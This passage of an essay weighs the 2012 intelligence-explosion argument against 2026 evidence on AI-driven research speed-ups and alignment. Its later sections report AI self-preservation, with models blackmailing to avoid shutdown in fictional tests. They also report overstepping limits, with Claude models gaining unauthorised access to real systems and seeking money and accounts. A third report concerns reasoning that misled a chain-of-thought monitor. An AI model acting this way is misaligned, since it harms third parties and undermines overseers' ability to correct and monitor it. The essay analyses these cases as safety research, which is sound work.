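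Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI helps to double the pace of progress, so that one year brings what would otherwise take two. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explained that the company can meet the threshold by either observing the doubling or expecting it. On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. It has not published the forecasts behind this claim, so the statement is weaker evidence than a measurement would be.

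In August Anthropic had put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version of the same report, and its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that the July models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. The gap between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in the measurements, so exactly when Anthropic crossed the threshold doesn't matter much.

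Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), by contrast, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" in the company's own AI research. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026) reported that the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and that the company attributed Gemini 4 Argon's above-trend score to more computing and organisational investment.

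A month later the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article uses the term for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. His remark may be compatible with the October finding, because AI could help with every new model without making progress faster overall. He could also have been referring to newer results. But if he meant that AI had already sped up the same work considerably, the remark is hard to reconcile with that finding.

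By September 2026 AI was writing 91.3% of Google's code changes, but only 11.9% of pull requests (proposed changes to a shared program) went through with fewer than three human instructions. People still had to steer or contribute to the rest. If AI did its share of the work instantly, the bottleneck formula would give a total speed-up of 11.5 times using the first figure and 1.14 times using the second.

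Neither answer means much, because a share of code changes is not the same as a share of design work. A one-line correction counts as one change, and so does a new training method. Choosing a question, interpreting an experiment and waiting for a training run to finish may produce no code changes. A change that took five human instructions could still have saved an engineer most of a day. The formula needs the share of research time that AI has taken over, which these figures don't measure.

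### Whether good ideas run out

The Vanderbilt philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that the idea of an intelligence explosion rests on unsupported assumptions about growth. He grants that machines may reach human-level intelligence but doubts that they would then improve fast enough, for long enough, to become thousands of times more intelligent than people. Even if their intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold increase would take twenty years. In one of Bostrom's models, it doubles in 7.5 months and approaches infinity at 18 months. Thorstad thinks such an extraordinary claim needs correspondingly strong evidence.

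Rapid growth often stops. A well-known model from 1960 fitted the growth of the world's population up to then and predicted an infinite population by 2026, but the population is about 8 billion. Similarly, a year of doubled progress at one company is much less than the sustained growth that an explosion requires.

Thorstad also argues that research gets harder as people make the easy discoveries. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but fewer than one by the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of research on computer chips fell 18-fold, and companies kept Moore's law going only by spending far more on research.

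Whether this would prevent an explosion depends on how quickly the work gets harder. Suppose that AIs do all the research, that each doubling of their ability doubles the research they do in a month, and that each doubling takes k times as much research as the one before. Each doubling then takes k ÷ 2 times as long as the last. If k is 3 and the first doubling takes 12 months, the next two take 18 and 27 months, and progress slows. If k is 1.5, they take 9 and 6.75 months, and infinitely many doublings would take only 48 months in total. Real progress would reach a physical limit first, but it would be very fast until then.

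Thorstad's chip example supports the objection less than it seems to. Doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 makes about 21.5 doublings, so an 18-fold fall in research productivity means that each doubling took about 18^(1/21.5), or 1.14, times as much research as the last. Because that is well below 2, a field able to double its own research workforce each time would have accelerated even as ideas became harder to find. Research productivity may fall more with each doubling in AI software than it did in chips. The calculation also assumes that twice as much ability means twice as much research, which is doubtful if something else limits research.

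Thorstad's argument about the burden of proof is stronger. He criticises Chalmers, on whom Muehlhauser and Salamon relied for the details, and their chapter does not estimate how much harder each improvement would be than the last. Their claim was weaker than the one in Bostrom's model because they did not specify a speed. But they did expect machines to surpass all of humanity, which a feedback loop alone does not guarantee.

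### Whether scarce computing would stop it

AI researchers need computers to test their ideas, and making more copies of an AI researcher doesn't provide more computers. An explosion driven only by better software would have to happen while the supply of chips stayed about the same. Huxiu adds that training a large model takes months and building data centres takes years, however good the designers are.

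Kwa borrows a rough formula from Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, in which the pace of AI research equals labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. With a fixed amount of computing, doubling the pace takes about 3.5 times as much labour. Cotra's estimate is higher, around ten times, because it concerns the progress of the models themselves, which also depends on the computing used to train them. To double that progress, AI has to make software improve two or three times as fast. Cotra squares this to get four to nine times as much labour, then raises the estimate to around ten because easy discoveries run out sooner when research goes faster.

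Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which fits Cotra's figure. Such reports may be unreliable, since developers in an earlier METR experiment believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower.

In both calculations, enough labour can make up for any shortage of computing. Other assumptions put a ceiling on what labour can do. Economists use a number, σ, for how easily one input can replace another. When labour and computing matter equally at the start, σ is below 1 and the amount of computing is fixed, even unlimited labour can speed up research by at most

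2^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

The ceiling is 2 if σ is 0.5, 16 if σ is 0.8, and 512 if σ is 0.9. If σ is 1 or more, there is no ceiling. A modest disagreement about σ can therefore lead one person to expect an explosion and another to expect a one-off gain.

Nobody has measured σ well. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using data on four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024. Their basic model implied that labour could easily replace computing. When they took into account that experiments have to grow along with the largest models, the same data implied that labour could hardly replace it at all. Davidson's finding that many new methods help mostly in large training runs is some reason to take the second result seriously, because small experiments could miss those methods.

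METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress at Anthropic from accelerating further, but Anthropic redacted that analysis too, as Mowshowitz noted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). The evidence also comes from a period when computing was growing quickly, by Kwa's estimate about threefold a year. On Greenblatt's weights, that growth would speed up research by about 1.6 times a year without any extra labour. The recent acceleration therefore can't show what would happen if AI labour kept growing and the supply of chips did not.

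### One project or many

The chapter also leaves open whether an explosion would happen inside one project or across the world. The economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued about this in 2008, in posts later collected as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. Yudkowsky thought a single AI could improve itself so quickly that it left everyone else behind. Hanson expected progress to come from many small improvements by different teams, who would copy and buy them from one another. In his view, machines could still transform the economy very quickly, but no single team would get far ahead of the rest.

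So far the process looks more like Hanson's version. Anthropic has made roughly two years' worth of progress in about a year, and other companies are automating their work too. Huxiu reports that AI writes between 80% and 90% of the code at Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic explained the redactions by saying that rivals could use the information to go faster, which fits Hanson's expectation that useful methods spread. But the redactions are also an attempt to stop methods from spreading, and a small lead could grow if AI speeds up research the most at the company that already has the best models. The difference between METR's 1.9 for Anthropic's models and 1.4 for all developers' models might be an early sign of this. It might also be an artefact of the tests, since METR thought that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than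 other companies' models.

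## Whether advanced AI would be dangerous by default

The chapter's claim about catastrophe doesn't depend on anyone building a hostile machine. Muehlhauser and Salamon argue that a sufficiently capable AI could destroy what people value as a side effect of pursuing some other goal. Following the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom, they expect almost any advanced AI to adopt four convergent instrumental goals, whatever its final goal is:

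- preserving itself, because an AI that no longer exists can't achieve anything
- preserving its final goals, because an AI with new goals would stop working towards its present ones
- improving its own intelligence, because better decisions make success more likely
- acquiring as many resources as possible, because it can put them to use

An AI with the goal of proving theorems, for example, would have a reason to avoid being switched off even if it didn't fear death, once it worked out that it could prove no more theorems afterwards. Muehlhauser and Salamon add that greater intelligence would make an AI better at achieving its original goals without giving it a reason to change them, so we shouldn't expect it to become kinder as it becomes more intelligent. Humans could not bargain with it either, just as chimpanzees cannot bargain with humans. They conclude that unless someone has "specifically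 programmed" the AI to preserve what humans value, it may destroy those things, and humans themselves, as a side effect of pursuing its goals.

### From useful goals to extinction

In a 2017 talk, Nate Soares of MIRI discussed the many goals that seem too small to threaten anyone, using the scene in Disney's *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Matthew Barnett quotes the talk in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023).

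Suppose the broom scores 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is not. Its expected score is the probability that the cauldron is full. If another bucket raises that probability from 99% to 99.9%, the broom gains 0.009 and loses nothing, however wet the floor gets. If each bucket also lowered its score by 0.01, it would stop. A small goal can therefore lead to unlimited effort, but only in a machine that maximises a score which leaves out the damage. Adding a penalty for wet floors is much easier than thinking of every kind of damage in advance.

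Human extinction would follow by default only if an AI maximised its goal, its goal left people out, and it had the power to override everyone. Muehlhauser and Salamon support the first condition mainly by citing Omohundro, who argued that AIs will converge on being optimising agents, with a strict division between their goals and their abilities. Developers can't point to such a division in today's language models, so the argument applies less directly to them than to an AI with a clearly separate goal.

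### Friendly AI and the chapter's advice

The chapter's solution is Friendly AI, an AI with stable goals that are good for humans. Muehlhauser and Salamon doubted that anyone knew how to build one. Brain emulations and other opaque designs, such as programs that emerge from simulated evolution, might have no clear "slot" for goals. A more transparent AI might have a utility function, a rule that scores every outcome, and prefer outcomes with higher scores. But human preferences are so complex and fragile that writing a good utility function could be extraordinarily difficult. They thought teaching goals through reward and punishment might be no easier.

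Muehlhauser and Salamon had little faith in the alternatives to Friendly AI. They argued that confining an AI, or installing tripwires to shut it down, would pit human intelligence against superhuman intelligence. An AI that only answered questions would have its own dangers, and other teams might soon build something less cautious. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel had proposed a "Nanny AI" to delay the singularity while people decided what they wanted, but Muehlhauser and Salamon suspected that building one would require solving nearly all the problems of Friendly AI. They thought a Friendly AI with enough of a lead could permanently prevent anyone from creating unsafe AIs.

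Muehlhauser and Salamon recommended "differential intellectual progress", meaning that work on safety should outpace work on capability so that the first superhuman AI is a safe one. Bostrom had already proposed slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. They extended his idea to theory because they thought a good outcome also depended on solving certain problems about decisions and values before AI arrived.

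### Hanson's reply

Robin Hanson replied to the chapter in the same volume, and Rob Bensinger of MIRI later reposted the reply as *2012 Robin Hanson comment on “Intelligence Explosion”*. Hanson thought the worry had little to do with AI. He argued that human power has grown at an accelerating rate throughout history, and that values have changed faster whenever power grew faster. Since people live at least as long as they used to, their lives now overlap with those of younger, more powerful generations whose values they dislike. Hanson illustrated this by quoting the chapter's account of superior machines with "descendants" in place of "machines" and "AI". He wrote that parents have always tried, "with modest success", to pass on their values.

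Hanson had made a similar argument against David Chalmers, and Muehlhauser and Salamon answered it in a footnote. They argued that earlier conflicts could wipe out groups of people, but a conflict with AI could end the human species. Hanson's reply doesn't address this difference.

Hanson called Muehlhauser and Salamon's solution "value totalitarianism", because a central power would control everything that affects values and hold back progress until that control was secure. The solution could work only if transparent AI was an early and efficient kind of AI. Either every team would also have to agree on good values, or the first successful team would have to stop all the others. Hanson doubted that this was feasible and distrusted the concentration of power it would need, but conceded that it deserved consideration.

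He was right to doubt that transparent designs would come early, since the leading systems of 2026 are opaque neural networks. His political objection is also fair to the chapter, which openly suggests that one Friendly AI could permanently block all unsafe ones.

Bensinger answered that people could also call a nuclear weapon or a computer virus their "descendant", but that would be no reason to treat it like a child. Anyone who makes the comparison has to show that AI systems resemble descendants in the ways that matter. Developers also have to choose some design. If one method produces a friendly AI and another an unfriendly one, either choice determines the AI's values, so the charge of brainwashing applies equally to both. This answers the complaint about imposing values well, but it doesn't address the concentration of power.

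A commenter on Bensinger's post added that human generations have rarely had both the ability and the desire to exterminate their elders. How much an AI's values would differ from ours is partly a question of fact, and language models have changed the evidence because they pick up human ideas about right and wrong from their training text. In this respect, they are more like descendants than the machines Muehlhauser and Salamon had in mind were.

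### Whether language models undercut the argument

Barnett argued in 2023 that MIRI's researchers should have become more optimistic after GPT-4. He distinguished the problem of specifying a function that judges outcomes about as well as an ordinary person does from the problem of making an AI care about that function. He said MIRI had treated both as hard, and that GPT-4 was well on the way to solving the first.

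In an old example of Yudkowsky's, someone asks a genie to get their mother away from a burning building, and the genie throws her out of it. This meets the request but is plainly not what the person wanted. GPT-4 could usually recognise such a mistake if someone asked about it. Barnett argued that people could now get usable judgements out of a machine, which Soares had said in 2016 would be "no easy task". Barnett did not claim that the model cared about human values, or that MIRI had expected advanced AIs not to understand them.

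Yudkowsky replied that he had never thought a superintelligence would struggle to predict human judgements. He said the difficulty was getting an AI to prefer what humans value, and that better predictions would not solve this. He thought the opacity of deep learning was a strong reason for pessimism, and that language models were a slight reason for optimism because people might be able to make them reason in readable English.

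Bensinger explained why preferences might be harder to instil than knowledge. Reality "bites back" when an AI has false beliefs, because its predictions fail and training corrects it. But an AI with bad goals can predict the world just as well as one with good goals. One critic objected that developers can penalise bad behaviour during training just as they penalise bad predictions. Bensinger answered that an AI with an unrelated goal might behave well because it believed this would serve that goal. It would then score the same in training as an AI that cared about behaving well, so training would not favour either one.

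Both sides are partly right, and the 2012 chapter is easier to judge than MIRI's views as a whole. Muehlhauser and Salamon named the difficulty of specifying human values as an obstacle, and it now looks smaller. "Specifically programmed" also turned out to be the wrong description, because models learned a great deal about human values without anyone programming them in. The worries about opaque designs and about learning from reward have held up better, because nobody can identify a language model's goal by inspecting its internals, and companies use reward to train it.

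In a more recent experiment, *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents about a specification, a text that describes how a model should behave, before the usual alignment training. Models given identical alignment training could adopt different values, depending on which specification the documents covered. Written descriptions can therefore help shape a model's values, as Barnett's argument gives reason to hope. But the result also supports Bensinger, because the alignment training alone did not determine which values the models adopted.

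### What the models of 2026 did

The clearest sign of self-preservation came from tests that used fictional ethical dilemmas. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) noted in *Teaching Claude Why* that models from several companies had sometimes behaved very badly in these tests, and that some had used blackmail to avoid being shut down.

This behaviour looks like a convergent instrumental goal, but Anthropic mainly blames the training data. According to Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026), the company thinks the models learned it from internet text that portrays AI as evil and determined to survive. On that explanation, the models were imitating a familiar character and had not worked out that survival would help them finish a task. Training on better stories might then stop the behaviour, but if survival were an instrumental goal,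 the behaviour could return whenever survival was useful.

Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. The models' own misbehaviour on one of the fictional tests fell to about zero, even though giving advice is quite different from facing a dilemma. Documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude and stories about well-behaved AIs also helped. Training on cases that closely resembled the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. The stories' success fits the imitation theory, but invented dilemmas can't show how a more capable AI would act if its survival were really at stake.

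Apollo Research, a safety laboratory, tests models for scheming, in which an AI secretly works against its developers' wishes. In July it found no evidence that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the earlier models it was compared with, according to its *Scheming research*. This is reassuring only to the extent that those models were safe.

The incidents that Anthropic assessed in September are closer to the accidental harm the chapter describes. During cybersecurity tests, four Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. Their instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected to it. Anthropic found that the models pursued their task recklessly and tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real.

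One of the models, Claude Mythos 5, tried to acquire money and accounts while working on its task. This resembles the resource-seeking that Muehlhauser and Salamon expected, except that the model sought what it needed for the task rather than as much as possible. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between models and no attempt to conceal anything. In some cases the models tried to stop the task, which is hard to reconcile with an AI that pursues its goal regardless of the consequences.

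Mythos 5's statements about its situation were a poor guide to its behavior. It repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated. When Anthropic reran parts of the episode with clearer signs that the surroundings were real, the model acknowledged the possible harm more often but behaved much the same until the evidence was unambiguous. A monitor that reads models' reasoning would have missed the incident, because the reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake. This weakens the hope that models that reason in English will be easy to supervise.

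The misconfiguration does not explain all of Mythos 5's unauthorised actions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the model also took such actions in a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave it internet access.

### Whether safety research has kept ahead

Safety and capability have no common unit, so nobody can compare their progress exactly. Safety has improved in some respects even as models have become more capable. When Anthropic recreated one of the test situations, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic was cautious about this result because the newer models took such actions only after stating, correctly this time, that their surroundings were simulated.

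Other evidence suggests that safety research is behind. Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed misbehaviour this serious, and the company could not find a single root cause in its training. Work on these practical problems of training and testing does not supply the theory of decisions and values that Muehlhauser and Salamon wanted in place before AI arrived.

None of the incidents in the tests was a catastrophe, which is consistent with the chapter, since it predicted disaster only from machines that could overpower humanity. In September 2026, Anthropic wrote that it is "critical that alignment and security mature faster than capabilities advance", and it supported a coordinated effort to pace the development of the most advanced AI. Muehlhauser and Salamon gave much the same advice in 2012. Their deadline was the first superhuman AI, so there may still be time to follow the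 advice, but in late 2026 safety research did not have the lead they wanted.
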